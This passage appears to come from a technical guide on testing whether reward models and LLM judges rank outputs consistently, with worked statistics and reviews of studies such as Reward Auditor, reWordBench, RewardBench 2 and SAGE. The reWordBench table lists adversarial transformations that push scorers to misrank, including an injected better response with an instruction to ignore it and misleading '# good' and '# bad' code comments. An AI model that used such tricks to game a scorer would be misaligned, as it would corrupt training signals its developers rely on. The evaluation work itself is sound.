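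Two standard corrections address this. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Suppose five fault types have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30. At the 5 per cent level, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It stops at the third, so it reports two fault types. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/5$, and reports the $k$ fault types with the smallest p-values, in this case four. Holm's method is better for a public claim that a scorer has a particular defect, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer who will investigate each finding anyway.

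If the scorer has to pass a separate test for each fault type, the claim that it passes every type needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim fails if any one test fails.

### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test whether a change to a prompt or response systematically weakens a reward model's preferences. They start from pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The model's confidence in the preferred response is

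$$M = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry loss. After changing the text, they calculate the confidence again, call it $M'$, and take the difference $\Delta M = M - M'$ for each pair. Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation between easy and hard pairs.

The test then asks how often chance alone would produce an average fall this large. If the change has no effect, a fall in confidence should be as likely as a rise of the same size, so the sign of each difference is arbitrary. The tester flips the signs at random $B$ times and recalculates the test statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error. If $c$ of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is

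$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

Suppose adding a typing error lowers confidence by 0.07, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.06 in four pairs and raises it by 0.01 in a fifth. Five differences have only 32 possible sign patterns, so the tester can check them all. Only the original pattern and the one in which all five differences are falls give an overall drop at least as large as the observed one. The exact p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so even this consistent drop is not significant with five pairs.

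Reward Auditor also reports an effect size, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which is 1.3 in the example. A reward model fails Reward Auditor's test only if the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size is above a margin the tester chooses. The margin is meant to exclude trivial falls, which become statistically significant with enough pairs. However, the effect size measures consistency as well as magnitude. If confidence fell by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size would be 2 even though the fall hardly matters.

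The sign-flip test assumes that, when the change has no effect, swapping the two confidences in a pair leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is stronger than assuming that the average stays the same. A change that raised confidence by 0.01 in nine pairs out of ten and lowered it by 0.09 in the tenth would have no average effect, but the differences would not be symmetric around zero, so the p-value would be only approximate. The test also assumes that the differences are independent, so pairs from the same base item should share a single sign flip.

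Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten kinds of change. Five changed the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link and typing errors. The other five changed the responses: synonyms, longer versions, Markdown structure, translation, and translation combined with length and structure. To correct for running ten tests, they used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method with a looser threshold for changes that seem more likely to have a real effect.

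In the chat subset, the paper's published results show significant falls in confidence on both groups of changes for 15 of the 26 models, and on at least one group for 22. These results do not support the paper's statement that 21 models failed on both. Translation significantly reduced confidence for 22 models and synonyms for 20, compared with 13 for an irrelevant web link and two for emphasis marks. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

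The researchers took five models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train a language model twice, once on clean data and once on altered data. The higher the risk, the worse the language model trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This suggests that the audit predicts something useful, but choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The training also used prompts from the same benchmark and the same kinds of change as the audit.

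Reward Auditor is closer to an invariance test than to a monotonicity test. A fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 counts against the model even though the preferred response still scores higher. But the test is one-sided, so a change that makes the model more confident never counts as a failure. Markdown structure made Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B more confident, with an effect size of −0.49, and a true invariance test would have flagged this.

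A tester can apply the same sign-flip test to built pairs by subtracting the faulty version's score from the control's for each base item. A significant positive average shows that the scorer penalises the fault more than a harmless edit. The tester still has to count the inversions to check whether the scorer is monotone, because a scorer that took off 2 points for the fault in most cases but added 1 point in a tenth of them would pass the sign-flip test easily.

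### Faults in the code

Some violations come from the software that runs the scorer. A user of RewardBench, a tool for testing reward models, found that one model's accuracy changed from 42.9 to 47.6 to 48.0 per cent as the batch size, the number of texts processed together, rose from one to two to three. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes the search for the cause. A model based on DeBERTa gave five copies of the same text, processed in a single batch, scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. The largest gap between these scores exceeds the 0.7 points that separated A0 from A1 in the earlier example, so a fault like this could reverse their order.

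The investigation found several other causes. Many reward models read the score at a special token that marks the end of the text, and the software sometimes cut that token off when it truncated a long input. Padding, which makes the texts in a batch equally long, could also affect the result, as could formatting the conversation differently from the model's training data. Turning off truncation and moving the padding to the other side of the text made the scores more stable, but Interconnects still expects an error of 1 to 3 per cent in most accuracy figures. A violation rate of 1 per cent could therefore come entirely from the software.

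For any single pair, a smaller score gap between the preferred and rejected responses makes it easier for this noise to reverse their order, and built pairs tend to have small gaps. Interconnects suggests that models with a small average gap are also more sensitive to the noise, but its figures don't clearly show that. After the changes, accuracy varied by about 1 percentage point across batch sizes both for a model with an average gap of 2.6 and for one with an average gap of 0.8.

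Repeating the test may not reveal such a fault, because the same batch can give the same wrong score every time. The alteration itself can also affect scoring in unintended ways. Deleting a fact shortens the text and so changes its padding, and a score change caused by the padding might look like a response to the omission. If truncation removes the end of a long answer, an error inserted there is lost and the two versions tie. Before the main run, the tester should score a sample one text at a time, score it again in mixed batches, and confirm that the altered words are in the input the model receives. After the run, the tester should rescore the texts in each violation one at a time.

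With LLM judges, the equivalent problem is output that the software cannot read. Usami and colleagues excluded one model because 211 of its 612 responses put the verdict inside formatting marks that their software did not accept. For models below their limit of 1 per cent invalid responses, they counted each invalid response as a failure. Dropping these responses would be risky, since a judge may produce more invalid output on the faulty versions than on the originals.

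### A minimum report and an acceptance bar

A reader should be able to recalculate the main result from the report. At a minimum, it needs to state:

- the scorer's exact version, prompt, scale and settings, the batch size, and the dates of the run;
- the number of base items and pairs for each fault type, and the estimated share of bad pairs;
- the number of correct orders, ties, inversions and invalid outputs for each fault type, with the same counts for the controls;
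- for graded series, the result at each step and the isotonic distance;
- the number of calls per version, the standard deviation between calls, and the tolerance;
- the intervals, with base items as the unit of resampling, and any correction for multiple fault types;
- the acceptance bar and the date on which the tester set it.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) observes that studies of LLM judges often compare them with human ratings without measuring how consistently each judge scores the same response. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports consistency and agreement with human ratings separately, because a judge can repeat the same wrong score.

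The acceptance criteria should depend on how the system will use the scores. A developer who filters out only the worst answers can tolerate more ties near the top of the scale than one who keeps only the best answer. The limit on inversions should be lower for those that reward a dangerous dose than for those that reward a misspelling. The criteria should also set a minimum for correct orderings, because a scorer that gives every answer the same score produces no inversions and would pass a limit on inversions alone.

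The tester should compare the limit with the upper bound of the confidence interval, not with the observed rate. In a further run by Usami and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b chose between identical copies in 2 of 102 cases. The observed rate was 2 per cent, but the upper bound was 6 per cent, so the result did not meet the 5 per cent limit. The test was too small to show whether the judge meets the limit.

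The table shows how many base items a tester needs to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 5 per cent, if each item supplies one pair. The last column gives the chance that a scorer with a true violation rate of 2 per cent will pass.

| Violations allowed | Base items needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
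| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

A test with 59 items would reject this good scorer more often than not, so a larger test is usually worth running. The tester has to choose the row before the run, because someone who starts with 59 items and keeps adding more until the count fits a row will accept bad scorers more than 5 per cent of the time.

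## Testing reward models for language

A reward model that returns one number is in one respect easier to test than an LLM judge, because it usually gives the same text the same score every time. The main exceptions are caused by batch and padding faults in the software. Averaging repeated calls gains almost nothing, so the tester can spend the whole budget on more base items. Scores have many decimal places, so exact ties are rare and nearly every violation is an inversion. It is harder to know which scores can be compared.

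### Scores without a fixed scale

If $c(x)$ is any number that depends on the prompt alone, the reward model

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

has exactly the same Bradley-Terry loss as $r$, because $c(x)$ cancels in every training pair. The loss therefore gives no reason for scores on different prompts to be comparable. If an answer about Apollo 11 scores 2.1 and an answer about tax law scores 1.0, the first is not necessarily better. A test that compared them could report an inversion in a model that orders every pair of responses to the same prompt perfectly.

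Some developers instead train a reward model to predict the ratings people gave to single responses. Those ratings set the scale of the model's scores, so comparing scores across prompts makes more sense for these models, to the extent that the raters were consistent.

The missing zero point also affects how a tester should summarise score changes. Suppose A0 scores 2.1 and A1 scores 1.4. The logistic function $\sigma$, which maps any score to between 0 and 1, gives 0.89 and 0.80, a gap of 0.09. Adding 10 to every score leaves the model's rankings unchanged but shrinks this gap to about 0.000006. Applying $\sigma$ to the difference between the raw scores avoids the problem, because that difference is 0.7 in both cases and $\sigma(0.7)$ is 0.67.

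### Contrast Instructions

An early test of reward models changed the prompt as well as the response. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Contrast Instructions, a benchmark of paired prompts that are similar but have different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the second asks about ROM. The prompts and preferred answers came from four existing datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases. The researchers paired two prompts if a language model's numerical representations of them were close but not nearly identical.

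Each item has prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$ with their answers $y_A$ and $y_B$. Response consistency is the share of items in which the right answer beats the other one on the same prompt:

$$r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_A,y_B).$$

Instruction consistency keeps the answer and changes the prompt:

$$r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_B,y_A).$$

| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
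| LLaMA-7B reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| The same with both repairs | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The human figures come from a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 items. Even they disagreed with the expected order on more than one item in six, so some items are probably ambiguous.

The low response consistency is a real defect. These reward models ranked 75.6 per cent of ordinary preference pairs correctly, yet they could barely identify which of two answers belonged to a prompt. The instruction consistency result is weaker evidence of a defect because it compares scores across prompts, and a model with a different $c(x)$ for each prompt could fail this test while ranking responses perfectly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective trains models to rank responses, not instructions, but they treat both measures as requirements.

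Their first repair, ConvexDA, makes five versions of each training example by replacing words with synonyms, and trains on one that lies at the edge of the group when the texts are plotted by meaning. When scoring a response, the second repair, RewardFusion, finds training examples that closely resemble it and averages their scores with the response's own. This could be a drawback in a monotonicity test. A0 and A1 differ by one digit, so RewardFusion would probably find the same examples for both, and the averaging would shrink the gap between their scores.

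Both repairs helped a little. The models are from 2023, so their scores are not evidence about current models, but comparing the scores with ordinary accuracy is still useful because it shows how much a standard test can miss.

### What reWordBench changes

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models keep their rankings when the text changes in ways that should not matter. It applies 28 transformations to the response pairs in RewardBench, and most of the transformations change both responses in the same way. Putting quotation marks around a response might justify a lower score, but putting them around both responses gives no reason to reverse the ranking. Comparing rankings is a sensible way to test a model whose scores have no fixed scale, because it never requires a score to stay the same.

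The researchers tested seven reward models that return a number and three language models that choose between two responses. All ten were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after some of the transformations. Skywork 8B and InternLM2 20B return numbers, while Skywork-Critic 70B chooses between two responses.

| Transformation | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
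|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Keyboard typing errors | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Better response added to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Prompt in a simple letter cipher (Rot-13) | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
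| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Code: variables renamed, spaces removed | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 96 |
| Code: "# bad" after every line of both responses | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Code: "# bad" on the better response, "# good" on the worse | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Code: the other response appended after the final return | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

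The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench, where every correct mathematics solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork 8B's accuracy fell from 95 to 73 per cent, so it had relied partly on the format. InternLM2's accuracy did not fall. Reward models can similarly exploit visible traces of editing in constructed pairs.

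Adding the comment "# bad" to both pieces of code hardly affected any of the three models, but adding "# bad" to one and "# good" to the other brought Skywork 8B down to 22 per cent. This drop is alarming if the model is meant to judge whether the code works, because comments don't affect that. It is less clearly an error if the model is meant to judge overall quality, since correct code with every line labelled as bad is a strange thing to give a user. Appending code after the final return is a fairer test because it leaves both responses equally cluttered. Skywork's 15 per cent on that test suggests that it may give too much weight to the last lines of a response.

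The paraphrase result is also hard to interpret. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them only on a small scale. In some RewardBench pairs, the correct order depends on a small detail, which a paraphrase could add or remove. Part of the fall of 8 to 16 points may therefore come from pairs whose correct order changed.

The fall in accuracy can also understate how unstable a model's rankings are, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If a transformation changes 10 per cent of the pairs from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points although 15 per cent of the rankings changed. The accuracy of one model, QRM 8B, rose from 70 to 91 per cent when "# bad" was added after every line of both responses. A test that measures only the fall in accuracy would pass this model, although it must have changed its ranking on at least a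 fifth of the pairs. A tester should count the reversals in each direction.

Different models failed on different transformations. The numerical model that was most accurate of the seven on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer choosing by RewardBench accuracy alone might therefore have picked a different model than a developer who also considered robustness.

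### Training on paraphrases

To repair the problem, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They started from human ratings of single responses, used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase each response $y$ as $\tilde y$, and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big],$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the weight of the second term. A model that gave everything the same score would make the second term zero, but the first term would penalise it for missing the ratings. The table compares the accuracy of this model with that of one trained on the ratings alone.

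| RewardBench subset | Standard, original text | Standard, transformed | Repaired, original text | Repaired, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The most encouraging result is that the repair carried over from paraphrases to very different transformations. But it lowered accuracy on the original text in every subset, which makes the gain in robustness look larger than it is. In Chat Hard, the accuracy lost to transformation fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, which the paper describes as roughly halving it, but a little over half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original text. In Safety, all of the improvement does, and the repaired model is less accurate than the standard one on both original and transformed text.

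A scorer trained to ignore changes in wording might also become worse at detecting small changes that matter, such as 1968 in place of 1969. The experiments on reWordBench can't show whether this happens, because its transformations are meant to preserve the ranking. A developer who trains a scorer this way should run a monotonicity test before and after the training.

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses from a language model, and in a separate experiment trained the language model on the chosen responses. Llama 3 70B compared the outputs and picked those obtained with the repaired reward model in up to 59 per cent of cases. Among outputs of almost equal length, those obtained with the repaired model won 58 and 57 per cent of the comparisons for selection and 52 per cent for training. Each of these figures comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so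 the 52 per cent result could easily be chance. Llama 3 70B also wrote the paraphrases, so the repaired reward model may have learned some of that model's preferences. Human ratings of the outputs would be better evidence.

### Scorers of reasoning steps

A process reward model can fail on one step and still give the whole solution a sensible score, or the reverse. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to step-by-step mathematics solutions and measured how the score of the whole solution changed. GPT-4o wrote eight kinds of edit, four that should leave the score unchanged and four that should lower it. The table gives the mean change for two open 7-billion-parameter models, which score solutions from 0 to 1.

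| Edit | Expected change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | None | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add redundant words | None | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove redundant words | None | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step internally | None | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Add an unfounded assumption ("hallucination") | Fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
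| Substitute an unrelated question | Fall | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Fall | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models easily pass the invariance tests. Skywork's score falls by an average of 0.15 for hallucinated content, only 0.12 more than for harmless extra words. Qwen's score falls far more for hallucinated content than for any of its controls.

One reason for the difference may be how the step scores were combined. The researchers used the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step score for Skywork, in line with how each model was meant to work. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 because the second is faulty, the solution scores 0.3 under Qwen's rule and 0.8 under Skywork's. Skywork may therefore have given the faulty step a low score that the last step's score did not reflect.

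The models also have different targets. Qwen's developers trained it to find the first wrong step, while Skywork estimates the chance that the solution will succeed. In the paper's example of a hallucination, the edit adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. If the rest of the calculation never uses this assumption, the final answer is still right, so there is little reason to lower an estimate of eventual success. The edit clearly makes the solution worse by the criterion "every step is justified", but not by the criterion "the answer will be correct".

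Mean changes don't give the violation rate either. Qwen's results for hallucinations form two groups, one with a fall of about 1 and another with almost no change. If every change were exactly −1 or 0, a mean of −0.78 would imply that Qwen failed to penalise the fault in 22 per cent of cases, and a developer would want to know which ones. The researchers manually reviewed the pairs with changes above 0.5, which is the right check for harmless edits. For faults, the pairs with small changes need closer review, because the edit may not have damaged the solution.

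Some of the paper's descriptions do not match these averages. Skywork is described in the text as the model that reliably penalises an unrelated question, but it has the smaller mean fall in the table. Qwen is described in one caption as missing hallucinations. The averages for these two edits are therefore less certain than the rest.

### Sub-scores with names

Some reward models report separate scores for named criteria. ArmoRM, an open model based on Llama 3 8B, has 19 such scores, or "heads", with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network sets each head's weight in the final reward based on the prompt. A developer might use these scores to find out why a response scored well, but this works only if each head measures the quality it is named after.

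Preference data is a poor way to check whether a reward head measures the attribute it is named for. In an informal, non-peer-reviewed audit of ArmoRM, the verbosity head scored the preferred response higher in only 39 per cent of 800 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. The head may still measure verbosity, since people may have preferred the less wordy response in most of the pairs.

The audit then used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each response on five criteria. It selected pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on one criterion and by at most 1 on the others. The verbosity head ordered 95 per cent of the verbosity pairs correctly, while the helpfulness head ordered 67 per cent of the helpfulness pairs correctly. The verbosity head therefore seems to measure verbosity, but the evidence that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness is weaker. The other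 criteria could have influenced both results, since their ratings could still differ by up to 1 point.

Constructed pairs would test this more directly. Changing 1969 to 1968 in A0 should lower the correctness score and leave the verbosity score unchanged. Repeating a sentence should raise the verbosity score without raising the correctness score. A tester could put the results in a grid, with a row for each fault and a column for each head, and look for drops in score outside the expected cells. A head that reacts to every fault measures overall quality rather than the attribute it is named for.

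### Whether test results predict usefulness

A developer wants to know whether a reward model that does well in a test will also choose better outputs or help train a model to produce them. Of the studies covered here, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison between test scores and performance in these uses. Its benchmark gives a reward model one correct response and three wrong ones, and counts a success only if the correct one scores highest, so guessing gets 25 per cent. The six categories are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers.

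That sixth category, "Ties", comes closest to an ordering constraint. For "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score above every wrong answer. The correct colours are equally good answers, so their scores may differ, but the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones should be smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and a wrong answer 1.0, the model passes, because the gap between "green" and the wrong answer (1.6) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.4).

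To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts how well a reward model selects responses, the researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks and used each of 113 reward models to pick one. A model's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected. Scores in the factual accuracy category predicted this quality best. Some of the wrong responses in that category came from a model instructed to make subtle errors, much as in a built pair. Scores in the Ties category were less predictive, probably because none of the seven benchmarks requires the ability it tests. The 113 models varied widely in quality, so the correlation may be lower among the few that a developer would seriously consider.

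*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also found a positive relationship between benchmark results and best-of-N selection. Results on lists, where the reward model had to place a winner above every loser, predicted selection better than results on single pairs. The lists are also harder: GPT-4o ordered 82 per cent of the helpfulness pairs correctly but succeeded on only 64 per cent of the lists. This is a reason for a monotonicity test to report whether the best version in a graded series scores highest, as well as the share of pairs ordered correctly.

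Reinforcement learning gave a much less tidy result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Very weak reward models led to worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced language models of similar quality. These performed about as well as a comparison model that scored 60.3 on those tasks. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model, or had learned from a different kind of prompt. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the language model.

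This fits the earlier theoretical result that a reward model can rank responses well and still make training slow if its scores are too close together. It also fits the 2026 study *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, in which accuracy on the training prompts predicted success better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

All these comparisons use accuracy, and none measures violation rates on pairs with a single fault. The closest evidence on robustness comes from studies that changed or audited a reward model and then used it. The repaired model in reWordBench chose better outputs despite its lower benchmark accuracy, and Reward Auditor's risk measure predicted how much altered data harmed training. Shen and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of a language model trained with a more consistent reward model in 42 per cent of comparisons, and those of a model trained with the standard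 reward model in 31 per cent. People also rated the first model's answers as more useful but hardly more factual. However, Shen and colleagues trained the more consistent reward model on extra examples in the Contrast Instructions format, not with ConvexDA or RewardFusion, so the new data could have helped for reasons unrelated to consistency.

Violations are worth measuring even where accuracy predicts selection well. Suppose 1 per cent of a language model's responses contain a fault that the reward model scores above everything else. Only about 2 per cent of random response pairs contain exactly one such response, so the fault can lower accuracy by at most about 2 points. But when the reward model selects from 16 responses, it will pick a faulty one whenever at least one is present, which has a probability of $1-0.99^{16}$, or 15 per cent. With 64 responses, the probability is 47 per cent.

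If a fault appears in one response in 100,000, selecting the best of 64 responses will almost never find it, although reinforcement learning might. A violation rate is therefore much more informative alongside an estimate of how often the language model makes that fault, which the tester can get by sampling the model's outputs before and during training.

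## Checking a judge's answers against one another

A monotonicity test needs outputs whose order the tester already knows. Ordinary answers to an open question may have no known order, but the tester can still check whether a judge's verdicts on them are consistent. If the answers can be ranked by quality, correct verdicts must fit that ranking, so a set of verdicts that fits no ranking contains at least one mistake. As with the logical checks of forecasts and bail decisions, this check doesn't identify which verdict is wrong.

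### Three kinds of conflict

In an order-swap conflict, the judge picks output A when A comes first and output B when B comes first, so at least one of these verdicts must be wrong.

In a cycle, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The output it selects then depends on the order of comparisons. If it compares A with B first and then the winner with C, it selects C. If it compares B with C first and then the winner with A, it selects A.

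In a score-comparison conflict, the judge gives A an 8 and B a 7 when it scores them separately, but picks B when it compares them directly.

Scores given separately cannot form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Treating small differences as ties can still make the comparisons inconsistent. If differences of up to 0.5 count as ties, a score of 8.0 ties with 8.4, and 8.4 ties with 8.8, but 8.0 loses to 8.8.

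Conflict rates are easier to interpret alongside the rates that guessing would produce. A judge that tossed a coin for every comparison would change its verdict after half of all swaps but produce cycles in only a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cycles. A cycle rate of 5 per cent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since it is a fifth of the rate expected from guessing.

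### Swaps and the nearest ranking

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses a test suite called SAGE, which is unrelated to SANE, to measure conflicts among a judge's answers. The suite has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set.

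The pair-level measure is the share of pairs in which the two presentation orders give different results. The ranking-level measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before the whole set fitted a ranking, with ties allowed:

$$\min_{O}\sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{I}\big[y_{ij} \ne p_{ij}\big].$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the judge's verdict when answer $i$ comes before answer $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies. Six answers have 4,683 possible rankings when ties are allowed, so a computer can try them all.

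If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, reversing the last preference gives the consistent ranking A, B, C, so only one pair has to change. But the formula counts both presentation orders, so its value is 2 when the cycle is the same in both.

| Judge | Swap conflicts, easy | Swap conflicts, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
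| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 2.49 | 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Conflicts become much more common when the answers are similar, as they are in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. The human figures, from the small student experiment mentioned earlier, combine disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person.

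The ranking-level measure adds little to the pair-level one. No ranking can agree with both verdicts in a swap conflict, so each conflict requires at least one change. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 swap conflicts per question, which account for at least 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, they account for at least 6.54 of 6.70. To check for cycles, a tester can recalculate the measure using only the pairs whose verdict stays the same after the swap.

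Both measures correlate strongly with judges' error rates. Across 13 judges and 599 questions with known labels, the rank correlation was 0.89 for swap conflicts and 0.88 for the ranking-level measure. As with RewardBench 2, the correlation may be weaker among judges of similar ability.

The study suggests that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. To test this, a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it in every comparison. Swap conflicts fell by 16.1 per cent and the ranking-level measure by 11.0 per cent. Shifting criteria may therefore cause some conflicts, but most remained when the rubric was fixed.

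### More cycles when the outputs are close

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in an LLM judge's preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. For each pair of responses, they calculated the judge's probability of preferring one to the other, averaging two calls in each presentation order.

The hard measure is the share of prompts on which three verdicts contradict one another. A probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, and some contradictions involve ties, as when A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

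The soft measure also uses the size of each preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability $\phi_{AB}$ of preferring A to B implies a quality gap of

$$s_{AB} = \ln\frac{\phi_{AB}}{1-\phi_{AB}},$$

and the gaps should add up, so that $s_{AC} = s_{AB} + s_{BC}$. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each time, it should prefer A to C with probability 0.845. If the actual figure is 0.55, the hard measure finds nothing wrong, but the soft measure records a deviation. It makes this prediction for each of the three pairs and averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, between prediction and result. (The paper's formula for the predicted probability has a sign reversed.) A positive value doesn't rule out a ranking. In this example, the judge still ranks A above B above C.

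The table gives the results for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The strict column drops the tie band, so nearly every verdict has a winner.

| Models that wrote the responses | Hard measure | Hard measure, strict | Soft measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 |
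| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 |

Contradictions are most common when all three models are close, but most of them involve near-ties. Only 23 of the 805 prompts in the last row gave a contradiction under the strict measure, and on 22 of those 23, the result of at least one of the three comparisons changed when the responses swapped places. Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that position bias is not the only cause of cycles, because some occur without it, but only one prompt in this group gave such a cycle.

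Asking the judge to reason before its verdict had mixed effects. In the same group, the number of prompts with no swap conflict rose from 217 to 301, but the number with a contradiction rose from 68 to 153. A test that measured only swaps would have shown an improvement. SAGE reports results more favourable to reasoning. Most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation, although some of the strongest were unaffected or improved on the hard set.

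### Effects on leaderboards

AlpacaEval ranks language models by how often their responses beat those of one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61 per cent of positions on average.

The judge's errors don't necessarily explain all of these inconsistencies. Suppose the responses of models A, B and C rank, from best to worst, ABC on one prompt, BCA on a second and CAB on a third. A judge that ranks every response correctly will find that A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Cycles between models can therefore arise without a cycle on any single prompt. The researchers found no cycles between models in their main experiment, only slightly inconsistent win rates. A cycle did appear when they used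 a single call with the responses in random order.

One remedy for inconsistent judgments is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is matched against every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into one ranking. This stops the ranking from depending on one opponent, though the judge remains inconsistent. A new entrant to a 20-model leaderboard needs 19 matches instead of one. Choosing each opponent based on the results so far, as in a binary search, reduces this to about five matches with almost the same accuracy.

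The table shows the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

| Ranking method | No correction for length | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 | 0.950 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.964 |

The tournament helped, but correcting for the judge's preference for long responses helped much more. A judge can have that preference without producing any cycles, so checking for cycles would not reveal it.

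### Scores that disagree with comparisons

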